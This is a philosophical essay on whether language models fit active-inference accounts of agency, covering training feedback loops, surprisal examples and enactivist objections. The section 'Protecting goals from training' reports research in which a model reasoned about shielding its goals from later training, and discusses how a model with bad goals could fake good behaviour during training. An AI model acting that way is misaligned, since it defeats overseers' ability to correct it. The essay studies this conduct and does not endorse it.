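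The resemblance is closer when a training run computes the loss on each text before learning from it and uses each text only once. The summed loss is then the surprisal of the data under the whole learning procedure, though it depends on the order of the texts and still isn't the Bayesian average.

Training also partly makes sense of Hohwy's requirement that a model exists because it is used to explain observations. A network's weights have the values they do because those values predicted text well. But after training stops, the weights would stay the same even if the network mispredicted every text it was given. A weather model likewise persists even if it forecasts badly, whereas a rat has to predict its surroundings well enough to stay alive.

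### A network that reads its own text

In this constructed example, a fixed network always gives the tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If it reads text in which the three are equally common, its average surprisal per token is

(−ln 0.7 − ln 0.2 − ln 0.1) / 3 ≈ 1.42 nats

If it reads text sampled from its own probabilities, the average is

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.80 nats

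The network's outputs have made its inputs much less surprising, but they have not helped to maintain the network. Its weights have not changed, and it is no less likely to be deleted. It would also score 0.80 on text from any other source with the same frequencies, such as a copy of itself on another computer.

The network also doesn't choose its tokens to keep surprisal low. Always writing A would reduce the average surprisal to 0.36 nats, but a network that samples from its probabilities writes C one time in ten, with a surprisal of 2.30 nats. Those probabilities come from what people write, which is a reason not to treat them as prior preferences that the network writes to fulfil. For example, a language model may give a high probability to a death threat from the villain of a thriller because it predicts how thrillers are written, not because it prefers threats.

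The text is evidence of what produced it, like the print the householder made by pressing her own boot into the snow. On average, each token adds about 0.30 nats of evidence for the network over the uniform source. After ten tokens, the odds are typically about 19 to 1 that the network wrote the text, whether or not the network still exists.

The example contains a version of the dark room problem. If the network kept learning from the uniform source, it could at best give each token a probability of one third, with an average surprisal of 1.10 nats. An agent that only minimized surprisal and could choose what to read would do better to read its own text than to learn about the source.

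### The loop from action to perception

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models already have most of what active inference requires. They compare training to an odd kind of perception, like overhearing human conversations that switch every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. A listener who heard that a woman had drawn her sword and called for the death of heretics would have to consider that the speakers might be discussing history, a fantasy story or a video game. Kulveit and colleagues think language models sometimes present false statements as fact partly because nothing ties their predictions to one time and place.

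Language models also act, on this view, because their outputs affect the world. People publish the text, carry out the plans, feed the output into other software and pick up ideas from it. In 2023, developers trained a new model about once a year, and the effects of earlier models mostly didn't reach its training data. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that the loop from action back to perception was open, but that developers would close it because customers want systems that adapt quickly and work independently.

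They foresaw three ways of closing the loop. Model-written text could spread on the web and enter the next model's training data, developers could train new versions on users' conversations, or a model could learn continuously from its own outputs and the replies. Continuous learning would make the tightest loop, because it would have the shortest delay and draw the largest share of its data from the model's own interactions.

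Part of this loop has since closed. A programming agent runs its code, reads the error message and tries again within a few seconds. *Predictive Minds* counts live web access as only a minimal version of the loop, because nothing the model does after release changes its weights. Training has changed too. According to *GLM-5* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, the model's developers trained the previous version partly by iterative self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. For GLM-5, they built reinforcement learning methods that let the model learn continuously from long interactions. The model's outputs therefore determine much of what it learns from, but only during training, not while customers are using it.

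Kulveit and colleagues predicted that closing the loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents. This doesn't follow from the loop alone. In reinforcement learning, the updates favor whatever earns reward. A programming agent does well when its code prints the correct answer, even if that answer is surprising, and does badly when its code fails, even if it predicted the failure exactly. In ordinary training on text, each update treats the text as fixed and raises the probability the model assigns to it. The update doesn't account for how the text would have differed if an earlier model had written something else, so it doesn't favor outputs for having made the world easier to predict.

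A loop could have such an effect without any such calculation. Suppose a model produces a clear explanation of a formula, students repeat it online, and the next model learns it from them. The explanation has survived by changing the world, but it survived because people found it worth repeating, and people also repeat jokes and news, which are often surprising.

### What passive training leaves out

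*Generating meaning*, whose authors include Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and Clark, describes a deeper difference between organisms and generative AI. Both have generative models, but an organism's model has to predict and control what the organism will sense when it acts. Organisms constantly test their models by intervening in the world, and the paper argues that genuine understanding depends on this. A model that learns passively from text gets no such tests. Kulveit and colleagues replied that the difference is one of degree and might mostly disappear as the feedback loop between a model's actions and what it later observes tightens.

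There are two claims here, one about how a model connects to the world and one about what the model is for. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) make the second clearer in *Shared worlds, shared minds*. They write that organisms "learn while they survive", and that an organism's model therefore includes what is good or bad for it. They describe current training as almost entirely passive and without intrinsic goals. One alternative they consider is learning by interaction, which doesn't require a body. For example, a digital sports coach could give advice, track how the athletes performed and learn which advice worked.

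Such a coach would meet the standard for understanding in *Generating meaning*, or at least a good part of it, because its own interventions would test its model. But it would be no worse off if every athlete lost, so interaction can connect a model to the world without giving it a purpose of its own.

*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what organisms have instead. When researchers held still a *C. elegans* worm, which has fewer than 400 neurons, its neurons kept cycling through patterns of activity that correspond to crawling forwards, reversing and turning. The worm's model, if it has one, is mostly of its own movements, and it doesn't come from a large collection of data. In more complex animals, a system that anticipates the body's needs also evaluates outcomes, so needs and goals are there from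 the start. Animals can also predict and partly cancel the sensations that their own movements will cause, which helps them distinguish those sensations from ones with other causes.

Language models have trouble distinguishing their own outputs from other text, because whatever they write becomes part of their input. *Predictive Minds* compares this to a psychiatric condition in which people feel that something else controls their movements. Chat systems now usually mark which parts of a conversation the model wrote, but when a model processes its old outputs from the web, they may have no such mark.

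The 2026 paper defines training as passive when someone other than the learner selects the data. By that definition, much of GLM-5's reinforcement learning isn't passive, since the data come from the model's own attempts. The paper's remark that current systems "largely lack autonomy and goals" is therefore only partly right. AI agents do pursue goals, in that they keep working towards a result, but the goals come from users and developers. Pezzulo and colleagues also concede that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution.

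Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, similarly argues that agents that learn from their own experience still depend on people to design their rewards. In Wen's example, a laboratory assistant has instructions to finish a test efficiently. When the mixture unexpectedly turns acidic, a reward for speed may lead the assistant to pour in a strong base and splash it. Wen would replace the rewards with active inference, so that avoiding spills becomes one of the agent's prior preferences. The assistant might behave more safely, because it would measure the acidity before acting, but its aims would be no more its own than before, since somebody would still have to give it that preference.

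*Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) applies expected free energy to language models in another way, treating the answers a model generates as observations and a goal distribution as prior preferences. The model can make its observations match its preferences just by changing its answers. Whether those answers also become more accurate depends on how well the goal distribution tracks the truth. If it didn't track the truth, the method would have the same weakness as sensor tampering.

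### Feedback through training data

*Predictive Minds* treats the line of successive models as the most serious candidate for a future agent. For the line to qualify, each model must be similar enough to the next for the later one to identify with the earlier. The constructed network with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 shows how feedback through the training data might affect such a line.

Suppose that half of each new model's training text comes from the previous model and half from people, who use the three tokens equally, and that each new model learns the exact frequencies in its training text. The share of A falls from 70% in the present model to 52% in the next, and to 38% two models after that. Successive models gradually come to match what people write, and training on the previous model's text only slows this down.

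Now suppose that each model always writes its most probable token. The training text will then be 67% A and 17% each of B and C. The next model's average surprisal on that text is 0.87 nats, compared with 1.10 for text written by people alone, and it stays at 0.87 in every later generation. The models have made their training text more predictable and kept it that way, as an animal does with its environment through niche construction. But this happened because of how the engineers chose to generate text, not because any model aimed at it.

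If the models learned only from each other, their output could lose all connection to what people write. In a sample of 20 tokens from the original network, there is a 12% chance that C never appears. A model that learned its frequencies from a sample without C would never produce C, and neither would its successors. Their surprisal would fall even as they modeled the outside source less accurately.

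Models also inherit behavior from earlier models through their developers. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behavior developers choose for present models will have a large influence on future ones, even though the documents that set out this behavior are written for the short term. OpenAI's, for instance, is meant to apply for up to three months. If Forethought is right, a line of models has some continuity of character as well as a shared name.

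A line of models also passes the test of lasting because of its results, since a company is unlikely to build a successor to a model that nobody wants. But the line continues because its models are useful to people, and low surprisal matters only to the extent that it makes them useful. A dog breed similarly continues because people want the puppies, and this doesn't make the breed an agent that maintains itself.

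Selection also happens within a single training run, among a model's traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. A trait can spread because it leads to reward, so persistence here does depend on results. But a trait that helps a model earn reward needn't make the model's observations more probable.

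### How to test for steering

Kulveit and colleagues don't test whether models steer towards input they can predict. The surprise-minimizing Tetris agents of Berseth and colleagues steered towards such input, but only because their reward was the log probability of what they saw. The interesting question is whether a model does this without such a reward.

To test whether an agent prefers text that its underlying network can predict, an experimenter could give it a task and two equally useful databases, one of which is easier for the network to predict. If the agent usually consulted that one, the experimenter would reword the databases so that the other became easier to predict, and see whether the agent switched. The two databases would have to lead to the same success on the task, since the agent might otherwise choose predictable text just because it is easier to use. To find out whether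 feedback causes the preference, the experimenter could train two lines of models. In one, each model's outputs would enter the next model's training data. In the other, filters would replace those outputs with similar text from an unrelated model.

Measuring whether outputs change inputs is easier. In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose a quantity called empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions could carry about the observations it expects next. They use it to distinguish low-agency from high-agency versions of an agent in a simulated maze.

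This measure would give a misleading result if applied carelessly to a language model. A network that writes one of three tokens and then reads it back has complete control over that part of its input, which amounts to ln 3 = 1.10 nats per token. Its influence on other people's text is a better guide. Suppose a model can ask a user either of two questions, and the user answers "yes" to one of them 90% of the time and to the other 10% of the time. The model's choice of question can then give at most 0.37 nats of information about the answer. Even this measures only what the model could do, since a chatbot might have great influence over its users' replies and never use it to make them more predictable.

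### Protecting goals from training

A recent finding looks more like self-preservation than anything above. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that in transcripts of routine tests, GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training. The tests didn't mention training, and nobody had prompted the model to consider it. In some transcripts it reasoned that a bad action taken now could be reinforced and so become more likely later. In others it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be.

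The model seemed to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals and pursue them afterwards. They guess that the reasoning developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

Protecting goals from training is different from self-evidencing. A bacterium can keep its surprisal low without representing anything that might change its goals, but a model can protect its goals from training only if it represents training and its effects. The two can also conflict. A model that wanted to write strange and original poetry might try to preserve that goal, and so keep producing text that it finds improbable.

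A model that protects its goals somewhat resembles the cold rat, which keeps its expectation of 37 °C and changes its surroundings instead. If the model's goals are its prior preferences, it is also holding its preferences fixed. But the rat's expectation stays fixed because it is built into the rat's body, not because the rat has considered the alternative. The model would protect its goals because, with different ones, it would later act in ways it now disfavors. Any planner has this reason, including one that maximizes money or reward, so the finding gives no special support to an account based on evidence.

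The finding does matter for the line of successive models. A model that chose its outputs for their effect on its successors would be deliberately influencing a loop that nobody controlled in the earlier examples. But it would do so to achieve its goals, and predictable input would be at most a means to them.

### Whether anything is at stake for the model

Enactivists object that nothing a language model does matters to it. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) explain why an organism's actions do matter to it. Because an organism is precarious, it has to avoid conditions that would kill it, and this gives it a point of view from which events can be good or bad. A correlation between its states and the world's wouldn't be enough to give it one.

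A typical language model's predictions don't maintain the chips it runs on, and a wrong answer does it no damage. An operator can pause it for a year and resume from the same token, which no one can do with a rat. So a rise in the model's surprisal may mean that something is wrong with the text or the model, but the rise isn't bad for the model.

Kiverstein and colleagues leave open the possibility of artificial agents. They grant that engineers have found it difficult to build machines that produce themselves, and turn to habits instead. A person who cycles to work every day stays fit enough to cycle, and if she stops for long enough, the habit may be hard to resume. They hope that a robot with habits that sustain themselves in this way would have something to protect. They think that adaptive active inference, in which a system chooses how to relate to its surroundings, could describe such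 a robot mathematically. They cite a simulated bacterium that learned to find food by minimizing expected free energy, but say they know of no formal models yet with the kind of dynamics they have in mind.

A software agent could easily have a habit that sustains itself. It might keep a note telling it to reread its notes each morning and copy the important ones, including that one. This routine would last only as long as the agent followed it. But a chain letter also lasts only as long as people keep copying it, and nothing is at stake for a chain letter. For something to be at stake, the habit must belong to something that would be worse off without it, and enactivists think this isn't true of the agent.

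Another reply is to make a predictor's survival depend on how well it predicts. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) proposes a population of artificial units that use up a form of energy when they compute. Units that predict and compress their data efficiently gain more energy than they use, and those that run out dissolve. The units have no explicit objective to minimize free energy, but the ones that happen to do so persist. Such a unit comes much closer to Hohwy's definition than a language model does, because it would last only if its model fitted its data. The units would pass all three tests if their outputs also changed their data.

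An enactivist can answer with Nave's point about metabolism, which is that a simulated unit never has to rebuild the material it is made of. A weaker answer is that the units die only because the designer wrote a rule that removes them. It isn't obvious why this should matter, since the rat didn't choose to live in a world where frost kills.

The same answer applies to a more realistic case, an agent that earns money by writing software and pays for its own server. If it predicts its customers badly, it runs out of money and the server company cuts it off. Its outputs change its inputs and its survival depends on the results, so it has more at stake than a chatbot. But if the company keeps the agent's files, someone can pay the bill a year later and start it again, as with the electricity control center in Nave's comparison.

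Whether this agent self-evidences depends on why a model's fit to its input is supposed to matter. If a system only needs to stop when its model fails, the agent qualifies, at least roughly, and engineers could build others like it. A stricter reading also requires the system to produce itself, which this agent doesn't do, however well it predicts its customers. Hohwy limits his claim to things that organize themselves, which favors the stricter reading, but how strict that reading is depends on what he counts as self-organization.
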